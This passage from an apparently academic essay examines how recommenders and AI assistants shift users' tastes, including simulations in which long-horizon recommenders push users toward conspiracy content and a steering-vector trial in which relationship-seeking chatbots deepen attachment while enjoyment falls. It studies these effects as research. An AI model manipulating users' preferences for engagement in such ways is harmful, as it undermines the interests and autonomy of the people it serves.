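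A defender could say that the lessons brought out the pupil's existing disposition to enjoy quartets once she could follow them. But the listener may also have always been disposed to enjoy the tracks after a year of hearing them. Unless the defender can distinguish bringing out a disposition from installing a taste, this reply applies to the tracks as well as the quartets.

Other versions of the principle do worse. One counts the preferences a person would have if nobody intervened. If she is about to swallow Arneson's pill because she thinks it is a sweet, those are the preferences the pill would give her, so bystanders would have no reason to warn her. Another counts whatever preferences she ends up with. She would prefer having taken the pill if she took it and having refused it if she refused, so this version can't explain what is wrong with slipping it into her coffee.

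A compromise would give new preferences less than full weight. If Arneson's old tastes get a weight of λ, as in the model of Bernheim and colleagues, his life after the pill scores 3λ + 10(1 − λ), or 10 − 7λ. His present life scores 8, so he should take the pill only if λ is below two-sevenths. One argument for this compromise is that a man who has lost all his attachments is partly a different person, so the pill partly replaces him instead of benefiting him. The argument is more plausible for the pill than for a change in musical taste, since people can even fall out of love without becoming someone else.

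### Good now, but not in advance

Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person from one point in time and bad from another. Her argument relies on transformative experiences, which can change a person so much that different things become good for them. She claims the argument works for the most widely defended accounts of wellbeing.

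At eighteen, the would-be doctor could have gone to medical school instead of running a household, and either would have changed her tastes. A medical career, with the tastes it would have given her, might have scored 9, against 6 for the household with the tastes it gave her. So the household was the worse transformation. Ten years later, she already has the tastes it gave her. Medicine would now score 5 for her, so pushing her into it would probably make her worse off.

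This shows another limit of the same-goods test, which compares new tastes only with old ones, although at eighteen she could also have acquired a third set. The listener, too, might now be better off keeping her tracks, even though two years ago she would have done better with a service that taught her to love something else. On Terlazzo's view, someone can criticise the change without insisting that the listener go back to her old tastes. The view also doesn't excuse the people who closed the medical schools, because they acted when the better transformation was still possible.

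### Brown on authenticity

Brown is concerned that people's capacity to be their authentic selves can also decline while their satisfaction rises. Brown considers two dimensions of authenticity. The first, from Harry Frankfurt, is acting on desires that one reflectively endorses. The second is self-understanding, which includes knowing what kind of life would suit one.

Brown thinks recommenders threaten the first by design, because they learn mainly from behaviour, which is poor evidence of what people endorse on reflection. If someone pauses at a video she considers a waste of time, a recommender will probably offer her more of the same. Many people seem to want to scroll but wish they didn't want to. In an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song that Brown cites, 78% of participants set binding limits on their own phone use and kept using the limits through the final weeks.

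Someone could enjoy the same videos more each month and increasingly regret that she does. Her tastes would pass the same-goods test, but she would resemble Parfit's addict, who satisfies her craving every morning but wishes she didn't have it. If authenticity is part of wellbeing, step 4 fails for her. On an experience account, it fails only if the regret makes her life feel worse.

Recommenders can also help people understand themselves. Brown imagines Hao, a bisexual man who has been with his wife since his early twenties and has thought little about his attraction to men. His feed fills with posts for LGBTQ+ people, and he starts to explore his bisexuality. The BBC journalist Ellie House reported a similar experience after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending stories and music about women who love women. Such a person might be better off even if she enjoyed her old favourites no more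 than before.

The feed can mislead people too. Farah, another of Brown's characters, is a progressive Muslim who sees a lot of conservative content and concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative. She cuts down on contact with her relatives, though the recommender may only have been responding to her neighbourhood. Brown therefore wants recommenders that users can control and that explain their recommendations.

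These safeguards would help Farah more than our listener, whose desires don't conflict. The listener likes the tracks and is glad that she does. The service may also have produced her gladness, just as Zinke's machine can change a person's wish to keep her preferences before it changes the preferences themselves. If she were told how she came to like the tracks, she might be less glad, or she might not mind and keep listening. If she didn't mind, anyone who still thought the change had made her worse off would have to point to something else she had lost, such as her ability to enjoy a forty-minute album.

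## What would a person's tastes have been without the system?

Even if the listener can no longer enjoy a forty-minute album, the music service may not be the reason. In the same two years she may have had a baby, started a noisier job or made friends who never play albums. Comparing her present tastes with those she had when she joined shows how much they changed, but not how much of the change the service caused. To estimate that, a tester needs her baseline tastes, the ones she would have had without the service. Nobody can observe these, but there are at least four possible substitutes.

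### Four possible baselines

Suppose her present tastes give albums a 3 and tracks a 7, as before, and that the four baselines would give these scores:

| Baseline tastes | Albums | Tracks | Apparent effect on albums | Apparent effect on tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her tastes when she joined | 6 | 4 | −3 | +3 |
| After two years without the service | 5 | 5 | −2 | +2 |
| After two years of randomly chosen music | 4 | 5 | −1 | +2 |
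| After two years with a good music teacher | 8 | 4 | −5 | +3 |

The apparent damage to her enjoyment of albums ranges from 1 to 5 points, although every row has the same listener and service.

A tester who uses a woman's initial tastes as the baseline attributes every change over two years to the service, even those caused by having a baby. The same tester would miss the influence of a service that keeps a person from changing. Suppose a boy joins at ten with a passion for cartoon theme tunes and hears little else until he is sixteen. If he still loves them, the service would seem to have had no influence, though most boys would have moved on.

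A beginner's initial tastes are also hard to identify. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) deals with systems that must infer what someone prefers while she is still learning what she likes. Her early choices are partly experiments, so a tester who takes them as her initial tastes could mistake what she discovered about herself for a change the system caused.

Imagining the same two years without the service handles both the baby's case and the boy's. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* defines a system as influencing someone's preferences if it changes the probabilities of how those preferences develop over time, compared with a system that always does nothing. This seems the right comparison for most questions about what a service has done to someone, but "without the service" can mean several things.

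If this service closed, the listener might join a rival that plays much the same tracks. A tester who includes the rival in the baseline would excuse both firms, since each would have changed her tastes without the other, but a tester who leaves it out would blame this service for a change that would have happened anyway. If her friends still use the service in the imagined two years, she will also pick up some of their new tastes, and the tester will treat that part of the service's influence as natural. The baseline is unclear even in one of the paper's own examples, where a recommender has to show either news or clickbait. The paper treats showing news as doing nothing, a choice it calls somewhat arbitrary.

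Carroll and colleagues would ideally like to know how people's tastes would develop if they could see and take in everything available and steer their own development. As a practical substitute, they use a random recommender. This removes the recommender's choices but leaves the catalogue as it is. If the firm has filled the catalogue with certain tracks, random selection will mostly play those tracks, and the tester won't hold the firm responsible for their effect on the listener. The tester could also blame a good recommender for leading someone to a composer she would never have found by chance. And two years of random music might put anyone off listening, which would make almost any service look good by comparison.

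A human alternative is a more useful baseline for systems meant to change people. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* mentions educational assistants and therapy chatbots, whose influence may be the main reason to have them. A parent choosing between a music app and a tutor wants to know how the child would turn out with each. But with this baseline, the app is judged harmful if it does worse than a tutor, even one the family may not be able to afford. The comparison also misses any harm the tutor would have done too, such as teaching the child to despise pop.

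*Constructive Alignment* (2026), which proposes limits on how far a system may move people from a baseline, notes that the appropriate baseline depends partly on a person's cultural and developmental context. Initial tastes are probably a good enough baseline for a fifty-year-old over a month, but a very poor one for the boy.

### Simulating a recommender before anyone uses it

Carroll and colleagues wanted to estimate a recommender's effect on tastes before a firm released it. Their method starts with logs from earlier recommenders, which record the items each user saw and chose. The logs don't record tastes, so the researchers assume that the probability of a user picking an item rises with e^(βv), where v is the item's value to her and β measures how consistently she picks what she likes. Given two items worth 0.8 and 0.2, a user picks the more valuable one about 65% of the time if her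 β is 1 and about 92% of the time if it is 4.

The researchers then train a neural network to estimate a user's next tastes from her history, adjusting it until those estimates, combined with the choice rule, predict her next choices well. The estimates depend on the rule because someone who nearly always picks the same kind of item could have strong tastes or mild tastes that she follows consistently. When the researchers gave the network a somewhat inaccurate rule, it still estimated tastes about as well as a method that had exact information about how tastes change. Larger errors in the rule made the estimates worse.

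To simulate a new recommender, the recommender selects a list of items and the network predicts which one the user would choose. The simulation adds the list and the predicted choice to the user's history, then repeats these steps. The results are averaged over many runs.

Earlier recommenders may already have changed existing users' tastes. A second procedure therefore estimates a user's initial tastes from her later choices, then predicts how they would have developed under a different recommender. This was somewhat less accurate in tests. It also goes back only as far as the logs do, so it can't correct for the effects of services she used before joining this one.

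The next step is to score the items that users chose under the new recommender. Let A be their total value by the tastes the recommender induced, B their value by the users' initial tastes, and C their value by the tastes that users would have had at each point under a random recommender. Carroll and colleagues treat A − B and A − C as distances from tastes they trust, and train the recommender with a penalty on both. If each distance has a penalty weight of ν, the recommender maximises:

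A − ν(A − B) − ν(A − C) = (1 − 2ν)A + νB + νC

The three scores have equal weight, which amounts to a ν of one-third, so the penalised recommender maximises their average. This is close to Pettigrew's proposal for weighing past, present and future selves, except that one of the selves here never existed.

### Tastes on a circle

The test used simulated users. Each user's tastes were a direction on a circle, and each item had a direction too. An item's value to a user was the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it was 1 if the item matched the user's tastes exactly, 0 if it was at right angles to them and −1 if it pointed the opposite way.

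In the simulation, users start with tastes near 130°. They expect future lists to resemble the most common items in the current one, and they tend to move towards tastes that would make those items more satisfying. Their existing tastes limit this change, with a weight of 0.9 against 0.1 for the tastes they might adopt. The rule adds these expectations to Bernheim and colleagues' theory of chosen preferences. The simulation therefore assumes that people come to like what they expect to get, and can't confirm it.

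The researchers also made users choose most consistently near 270°, where β is 4, with a smaller peak in consistency near 80°, where β is 1. Consistent users pick more of what they like, so a recommender that looks many steps ahead can raise its score by moving users' tastes to 270°. When items are chosen at random, tastes mostly drift towards 80° instead.

These are the average totals over 1,000 simulated runs, scored with full knowledge of the users' tastes:

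| Tastes used to score the recommender's items | Short horizon | Long horizon | Short horizon, penalised | Long horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induced (A) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial (B) | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Under a random recommender (C) | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Induced minus initial (A − B) | +3.72 | +7.57 | +2.59 | −0.93 |

The unpenalised long-horizon recommender scores even worse by the random baseline than by initial tastes, partly because it moved users' tastes around the circle in the opposite direction from the one they would otherwise have taken. An item at 270° is worth −0.77 to a user whose tastes are still at 130°, but −0.98 to one whose tastes have drifted to 80°.

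The penalty lowered the long-horizon recommender's score, as judged by the tastes it induced, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but a firm would notice a drop of about 30%.

### Is a large gap a benefit or a warning?

Each column holds a recommender's own items fixed, so the last row is a same-goods test. It favours the unpenalised long-horizon recommender and shows slight harm from the penalised one. Carroll and colleagues, who take a large gap as a warning, rank the four recommenders in the opposite order.

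In this case, there are good reasons to judge the recommender by users' initial tastes, or by the tastes they would have had under a random recommender, rather than by the tastes it gave them. The recommender picked the items and shaped the tastes, so the two would match well whether or not the change helped anyone. Its users could also have had much better items by the two standards it didn't influence. The penalised long-horizon recommender's items are worth 6.29 more by initial tastes and 5.66 more by the tastes users would have had under a random recommender.

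The size of the gap between a person's tastes with and without the system is a much weaker reason for concern, because a method that flagged large gaps would also flag the music pupil's teacher. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of trusted tastes is incomplete and that their method will sometimes penalize harmless changes.

The table also doesn't show how users with the long-horizon recommender's tastes would value the items that the penalised one served. If they would enjoy those items just as much as before, they would have lost much less. The simulation can't represent the best version of that outcome, in which a user is like the music pupil, who came to love quartets and kept her love of pop. On the circle, the average value of all directions is zero whatever a user's tastes, so, as with normalising by variance, she can't come to like some items more without liking others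 less.

The "distance" can also be negative. A recommender can reduce it by making people less satisfied with what they get than they would have been with their old tastes, and once it falls below zero, the penalty becomes a reward. This may be harmless at −0.93, but it is a strange thing to encourage. *Constructive Alignment* instead measures the distance between people's expected preferences under the system and under the baseline, which can't be negative.

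### What the learned model got wrong

A real firm wouldn't know its users' true tastes and would have to rely on the neural network's estimates. For the unpenalised long-horizon recommender, the network's estimates of the items' value were 5.58 by induced tastes and 1.28 by initial tastes. The estimated gap was 4.30, but the true gap was 7.57. For the penalised recommender, the two estimates were much closer together, at 5.42 and 5.57.

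The network still ranked the two correctly on the sum of the three scores. Penalised training also worked when the recommender trained only on the network's imitation of users. Its items were then worth 5.61 by the simulated users' actual initial tastes, compared with −1.24 without the penalty. So a learned model may be good enough to choose between two recommenders even if it predicts poorly how far either will move people. But a regulator who flagged only gaps above 5 would have missed the worst recommender in the table.

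The training data were also unusually helpful, because in half of the 10,000 simulated histories an earlier recommender served an even mixture of everything 80% of the time, which is very close to the random baseline. A commercial service that has always personalised its lists would have far less evidence of how people's tastes develop without personalisation. Real people's tastes presumably also respond to more than what is on the next list, as the researchers acknowledge.

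### Eight goals for a system that can change tastes

A better model of how tastes change wouldn't settle which tastes a system should serve. To isolate that problem, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* assumes that the system's designers already know every set of preferences a person could develop and how each action would change them. It then compares eight goals the designers could set.

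In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Under his original preferences, each step with conspiracy content scores −100 and each step without it scores 10. One exposure makes him a believer, and he then scores steps with conspiracy content at 100 and steps without it at −100. If the system stops showing him conspiracy theories, he goes back to his original preferences.

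| What the system maximises | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment, by the tastes of that moment | It converts Bob if it plans more than two steps ahead |
| Satisfaction over the whole period, by final tastes | It converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Satisfaction by initial tastes | If Bob starts as a believer, it keeps him one |
| Satisfaction by the tastes he would have had without the system | It can't help him improve on those tastes |
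| Satisfaction at each moment, without altering how tastes would naturally develop | It can often do nothing useful |
| Satisfaction at the next step only | It serves clickbait |
| Satisfaction by one "correct" set of tastes | Someone has to know which set is correct |
| Improvement on doing nothing, by every set of tastes he could have | It may have to do nothing at all |

The first row comes from adding up the scores at each step. Over two steps, converting Bob scores −100 + 100 = 0 and leaving him alone scores 20. Over three steps, converting him scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 30. The paper proves a more general result for cases with two sets of tastes and a one-way change between them. If the new tastes allow even slightly more satisfaction per step in the long run, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. A change that loses 30 points and then gains an extra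 0.1 a day breaks even after 300 days.

A system that plans only one step ahead avoids such investments but can still influence users in other ways. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but makes people distrust the recommender later, and only a system with a longer horizon takes that loss into account. According to the paper, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

A system that serves only someone's initial tastes can still have an incentive to change them, as a case adapted from Parfit shows. Derek longs to be a poet but would hate it once he became one. A system that serves his initial tastes pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, where each step is worth −10 by his new tastes. Using the tastes he would have had without the system doesn't help, because he would have gone on longing to be a poet.

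Serving people's initial tastes can also mean obstructing them. The paper describes a video game in which a person and a robot make soup together, and the person comes to enjoy whichever job she does. Each onion she delivers moves her halfway towards caring only about onions, and each plate moves her halfway back. If she starts out caring only about plates, a robot that serves her initial tastes would stop her from ever delivering an onion, even when the soup needs one. A robot that maximises her satisfaction at each moment might instead block the plates until she switches to onions, because each soup takes three onions and only one plate, so she would have more deliveries to enjoy.

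The last goal in the table is similar to the rule that both old and new tastes must approve, but stricter. Every set of tastes the person could come to have must rate the system's behaviour at least as highly as doing nothing. The system also can't choose a behaviour if another one that meets this condition is better by some set of tastes and worse by none. This goal works well for Taylor, who can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Every version of Taylor would rather have either career than stay undecided, so the system may encourage either one. But if a person's possible selves disagree about whether the system should act at all, it has to do nothing.

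A defender of moment-by-moment satisfaction could accept that Bob may be better off as a believer, if his scores of 100 are accurate. This conclusion assumes that satisfaction adds up over time and that Bob's scores before and after his conversion are on the same scale. Bob couldn't protect himself by reporting a stronger dislike. Over ten steps, he would have to rate the first conspiracy video below −800 to prevent his conversion, and his converted self could then raise its scores in response.

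### Same numbers, opposite verdicts

Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. She doesn't want to be nudged now. Once she has some energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her, including the next time she is tired. In the paper, Diana has exactly the same scores as Bob, so any rule that uses only the scores and how preferences change must treat them alike. Yet many people would nudge Diana and leave Bob alone.

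The two cases differ partly because conspiracy theories give Bob false beliefs. The paper's θ includes beliefs and moods as well as tastes, so a tester who kept beliefs separate could tell the cases apart. But the same problem can arise with tastes alone. A gambler who comes to prefer chess and a chess player who comes to prefer slot machines could have the same four scores, and both might have stayed as they were if nobody had intervened. No choice among the four baselines would distinguish them without some further view about chess and slot machines.

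In the paper, the researchers concede that a fuller description might separate such cases, but they doubt that anyone could write down everything that matters. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. That seems right, although a friend who drags Diana out for a run probably knows her fairly well, and she will tell him if he was wrong.

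## What have experiments on recommenders and AI assistants measured?

A complete experiment would measure how well the old and new goods each satisfy users' old and new tastes. None of the experiments described here made all four measurements, though one needed only a single extra conversation to do so. The others are useful partly because they show how easily a change in beliefs, habits or ratings can be mistaken for a change in tastes.

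### Predicted ratings pull people's own ratings

Many recommenders show users a prediction of how much they will like an item. *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2011) tested whether such predictions affect the ratings people then give. In the first of three laboratory experiments, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5. Most of them also saw a made-up rating of either 1.5 or 4.5, presented as a recommender's prediction for them.

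| When people saw the prediction | Average rating after a prediction of 1.5 | Average rating after a prediction of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| Before the episode, from a system described as experimental | 2.83 | 3.08 |

People who saw no prediction gave the episode 3.22 on average. Everyone watched the same episode, and the researchers randomly assigned people to groups, so the groups' tastes should have been about the same. In effect, the researchers measured a single cell several times, with results up to 0.7 apart. The equivalent gap on a scale from 0 to 10 would be 1.75 points, more than half the drop in our listener's score for albums.

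Adomavicius and colleagues showed some people a predicted rating before they watched an episode and others only afterward. The prediction moved people's own ratings about as much in both groups. Because a prediction seen afterward can't have changed how much people enjoyed watching, the researchers think it probably influences people as they decide on a rating. With only about 30 people in each group, they could have missed a modest effect on enjoyment itself.

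When the researchers described the system as being in an early stage of development, the gap between ratings given after high and low predictions shrank to 0.25 and was no longer statistically significant. People were therefore not simply drawn to any number on the screen. They may have taken a prediction from a good system as evidence about their own enjoyment, which would be reasonable if they couldn't decide whether a sitcom was a 3 or a 3.5.

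The other two experiments used a working recommender and altered its real predictions. In one, 197 people watched and rated television shows. Relative to the original predictions, their ratings were about half a point higher when the researchers had raised the prediction by 1.5 points than when they had lowered it by 1.5. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and each point the researchers added to or subtracted from a prediction moved the ratings by about 0.35 points. The journal article, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), also reports that the effect grows linearly with the size of the change.

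Later work by the same group found that each extra star in a song's recommendation also raised what people would pay for the song by 10–15%, according to the Carlson School's profile of Shawn Curley, one of the researchers. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, found that showing predictions as graphics instead of numbers weakens the bias without removing it. It also found that the bias arises partly because people give their ratings on a scale compatible with the one used for the prediction.

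The original experiments collected ratings straight after each episode or joke, so they can't show whether a year of inflated predictions would change what someone likes. Adomavicius and colleagues themselves asked how far a recommender could shift people's tastes if it kept giving them biased predictions.

### Recommendations change what people expect

MovieLens is a free, non-commercial website that recommends films but doesn't show them. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, ran an experiment there with 1,006 users for about six months in 2021. For each user, they took the 750 unwatched films that the site predicted she would like most and divided them at random into three groups of 250. The site could recommend films only from the first group. The researchers asked her what rating she expected to give films in the first and second groups, and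 how sure she was. They didn't ask about the third group. Asking about a film draws attention to it without recommending it, so the second group shows how much attention alone matters.

Recommending a film had a small effect on whether users watched it. They watched 3.0% of the films the site recommended, compared with 1.4% of those they had only been asked about and 1.2% of those in the third group. Recommending a film also made users much more likely to open the page with its trailer and synopsis. When a user had been unsure about a film, a recommendation made her more certain and brought her expected rating closer to the site's prediction.

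These are changes in belief. In the researchers' model, each film has a fixed quality for each user, who learns it by watching the film. Users in the study also became surer about films similar to the ones they had watched. So someone who watches one Danish drama and then three more may have just learned that Danish dramas suit the tastes she already had. Her viewing log would look much the same if the first drama had changed her tastes.

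The experiment couldn't have detected a change in tastes, because each user had films in all three groups. If a user had developed a taste for Danish dramas, it would have affected that user's viewing in all three. The ratings users gave after watching measure only their satisfaction with the films they chose, judged by the tastes they had at the time. To find out whether the recommender had changed those tastes, the researchers would have had to randomise people as well as films.

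### Eight million viewers and no satisfaction scores

Netflix has since run a much larger experiment, described in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026). Most of the researchers worked for Netflix. They wanted to know what people watched instead when a title became harder to find. Netflix took eight groups of about a million users each and, for five weeks, made one kind of programme more prominent for each group, such as films instead of series, and other programmes less prominent. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a set of series loses 100 viewings, of which 70 are replaced by films and 30 by not watching Netflix. The diversion ratio is then 0.7 for films and 0.3 for not watching.

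The researchers used the experiment to check a statistical model of viewing, whose predicted diversion ratios had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured ones. They had fitted the main version of the model to the viewing of about 2 million American users over 35 days in early 2025. Using it to simulate other recommenders, they estimated that engagement, the chance that a user watches something on a given day, would fall by 4% if Netflix went back to the type of algorithm it had used ten years earlier, and by 12% if it recommended whatever is most popular.

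They also asked why people who are recommended a title are so much more likely to watch it than an average user who isn't. They attribute 51% of the difference to those people being more likely to watch it anyway, 42% to choosing people on whom a recommendation has an unusually large effect, and only 7% to the effect it would have on anyone. So a company that credited its recommender with everything people watched after a recommendation would greatly overstate the recommender's effect.

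The model lets tastes change by recalculating each user's preferences from what she has watched so far. An analyst could therefore compare one title's scores for the same user in February and March, much as in a same-goods test, but the comparison would not isolate a change in taste because the model scores every title relative to not watching Netflix that day. If a series scores higher in March, the user may like it more, or her other ways of spending an evening may have become less appealing. The coffee drinker's purchases were ambiguous in the same way.

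Zielnicki and colleagues make no precise claims about welfare because the same increase in viewing could have different causes, which would affect viewers' welfare differently. Their experiment was large, but it measured viewing and not satisfaction, so it fills none of the four cells.

### Taking the system away

Some experiments have paid people to stop using social media. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited about 2,700 Facebook users before the 2018 American midterm elections. Some were willing to deactivate their accounts for four weeks for less than $102, and the researchers paid a randomly chosen group of them to do so. The people who deactivated reported slightly higher wellbeing, by about 0.09 standard deviations. They also valued Facebook less and used it less in the weeks after the experiment.

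In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott and colleagues report two larger trials, run before the 2020 election with about 35,000 people in total. They compared people who deactivated their accounts for six weeks with people who deactivated for one. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. These effects are small, but they are averages over people whose experience of social media varies a lot.

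In the first few days of a deactivation, a user is without the platform but still has the tastes it helped to form. Measuring her wellbeing then comes close to measuring S(x0, θ1), the cell that most other studies leave empty, although a wellbeing index covers much more than satisfaction with particular goods. As the weeks pass, her tastes may change again, which makes the cell harder to identify. Her lower use of Facebook afterwards could mean that she likes it less, has lost the habit of opening it, or has discovered that she doesn't miss much when she is away.

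### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but some people keep wanting a thing that they like less and less. Parfit's addict is an extreme case. She badly wants her morning injection but gets no pleasure from it.

The distinction between wanting and enjoying matters for the same-goods test because satisfaction can mean either, and services mostly record wanting. Plays, visits and minutes of use show what people go back to. If users enjoyed an assistant slightly less each week but missed it more when it was unavailable, its usage figures could still look excellent.

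Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tried to measure liking and wanting separately. They trained a "steering vector" for the open model Llama-3.1-70B, which is a pattern added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity as it writes. Adding it made the model joke, express feelings, claim experiences of its own and show interest in a continuing relationship, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant. Participants can often get a model to drop a written instruction to be friendly, but it is harder for them to undo a change to its internal activity.

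The researchers tested five strengths of relationship-seeking, from −1 to +1, with the ordinary model at 0. A preliminary test with 297 people confirmed that the models seemed more relationship-seeking at each step up, while their replies stayed almost equally coherent. By the researchers' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, so positive values aren't especially unusual.

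For the main trial, the researchers recruited a census-representative sample of 2,028 British adults. Each person talked to one randomly assigned version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether participants discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations. About 89% of participants finished.

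After each conversation, participants rated the model from 0 to 100. On average over the month, they rated the two relationship-seeking ("warm") versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the two relationship-avoiding ("cool") versions.

 

They found them no more helpful. The moderately warm version, at 0.5, was the most popular, and the warmest put some people off.

In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session, while ratings of the cool ones rose by 0.19.

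### Three cells out of four

These figures come unusually close to a same-goods test. The groups were random, so the first conversations show how well each kind of model satisfied the tastes people arrived with. The last conversations show how well it satisfied them after a month of that model. If the cool versions' first score counts as zero, the engagement ratings work out roughly as follows:

| | Original tastes | Tastes after a month of warm models | Tastes after a month of cool models |
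|---|---|---|---|
| Warm models | 11 | 8 | Not measured |
| Cool models | 0 | Not measured | 4 |

If the changes reflect tastes, a month with a warm model lowered people's satisfaction with that model by about 3 points, while a month with a cool model made people more satisfied with it. Satisfaction would have risen in both groups if people grew fonder of whatever they were given.

The changes in ratings may not reflect changes in taste, though. A warm model's jokes could become predictable, and people could learn that its expressions of interest were shallow. They might also come to expect more of a conversation before calling it engaging, which would change how they used the rating scale. General boredom with the study can't explain the whole pattern, because ratings of the cool models rose. But the conversations also changed from day to day, so people were rating different goods from the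 same model.

Each person rated only the model they were assigned, so the warm group's rating of a cool model is missing. If they would have rated a cool model at −6 by the end of the month, their new tastes would give them less satisfaction with both kinds of model, and the interaction term would be 8 − 11 + 6 + 0 = 3. If they would still have rated it at 0, only their enjoyment of warm models would have fallen, and the interaction term would be −3. One more conversation, with a model from the other end of the range, would have helped to show which was the case.

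### Missing the assistant more while enjoying it less

To measure wanting, Kirk and colleagues asked participants each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended. This "separation distress" was 6 points higher with warm models than with cool ones. It rose by about 1.9 points a week across all groups, and faster with warmer models. People's sense that the model understood them fell by 1.7 points a week, also faster with warmer models. This fall makes it harder to explain the growing attachment as an ordinary friendship that becomes closer as its novelty fades.

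Sadness at parting is an imperfect measure of wanting, because people are also sad to lose things they enjoy. Much of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model, so the rise may partly be a reaction to that loss.

The researchers therefore also tested behaviour by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the model at the end of the study, and 44% did. But the warm and cool groups didn't differ significantly overall, partly because people also said goodbye quite often to the coldest version. In a second trial, 1,506 people had only one conversation, and their odds of saying goodbye a month later were about half those in the first trial. The researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two trials, so this comparison is weaker than the ones within each trial.

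After the month, people who had used the warm models were 5.8 points more interested in seeking AI companionship than people who had used the cool ones, after adjusting for initial interest. A single conversation had no detectable effect on this interest. This is some evidence that repeated use changed people's interest in AI companions in general, not only in the model they were given, although they reported an intention and may not act on it.

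Kirk and colleagues also classed 23% of participants, based on their individual trends, as wanting the model more while liking it less. Some people would fit this pattern by chance because their ratings vary from week to week, so the difference between groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a warm model instead of a cool one, about one more showed the pattern. Among people who also discussed personal matters, it was one more for every 11.

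People who used the warm models also saw their assistant as more of a friend and less of a tool, by 14.5 points, and their belief that AI systems really are conscious rose by 4.9 points relative to the cool group. If someone misses an assistant because she thinks it may have feelings, her new belief explains at least part of her attachment. We can't tell from the trial how much she would still want the assistant if she stopped believing this.

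### A better mood but no better health

The warm models also left people in a better mood after each conversation than the cool ones did, by 2.53 percentage points, but this benefit shrank too. Mood after a conversation fell by 0.12 points a session with the warm models and by a statistically insignificant 0.04 with the cool ones. If both trends were steady, the warm models' advantage would have fallen from about 3.3 points to about 1.8 over twenty sessions.

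After four weeks, psychosocial health did not differ significantly between participants who used warm models and those who used cool ones. The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connection into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. The estimated difference in emotional health was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. The difference in social health was 0.04, also not significant. The estimates are precise enough to rule out large average effects over a month, but everyone in the trial used an assistant, so they don't show whether using one is better than not.

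The topic of conversation seemed to matter slightly more. People who spent the month discussing personal and emotional topics ended it with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who discussed politics. A comparison with people who had only one conversation suggests that the political discussions may have helped and the personal ones made no difference, but that comparison wasn't randomised.

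Ratings from a first conversation would have favoured the warm models by 11 points, nearly three times the gap a month later. A company that trains on such ratings will therefore tend to make its assistant warmer than long-term users would choose. It is uncertain how well this applies to current assistants, since Llama-3.1-70B is far smaller than the leading models.

### A chatbot or word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion app, or to play word games as a control, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants answered surveys on days 1, 7, 14 and 21. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on their social health or relationships. With roughly 90 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a small effect.

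People with a stronger desire for company tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike reported larger effects, good or bad, on their relationships with family and friends. Guingrich and Graziano didn't randomise how humanlike the chatbot seemed, and people who are inclined to see a mind in Replika may also be inclined to notice effects on their relationships.

The surveys covered participants' social lives, not their satisfaction with a fixed set of goods, so the trial doesn't fill any of the four cells. It is more relevant to whether something else in a person's life gets worse while her satisfaction with a chatbot rises. Four weeks after the trial, the researchers also checked whether people were still using the chatbot or playing the games, a measure of wanting that few studies include. They had predicted that the chatbot would be no more habit-forming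 than the games.

### A year with Character.AI

Three or four weeks may be too short for much to change. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used it most intensively at first tended later to use it more for companionship and to confide in it more. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number who described some form of companionship rose from 173 to 217.

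That increase may not reflect a change of tastes. It leaves out the 108 people who had stopped using Character.AI and everyone who didn't answer the second survey, so people who never came to like chatbot companionship may have left. Those who stayed may also have learned what a chatbot could offer them, as the MovieLens users learned about films.

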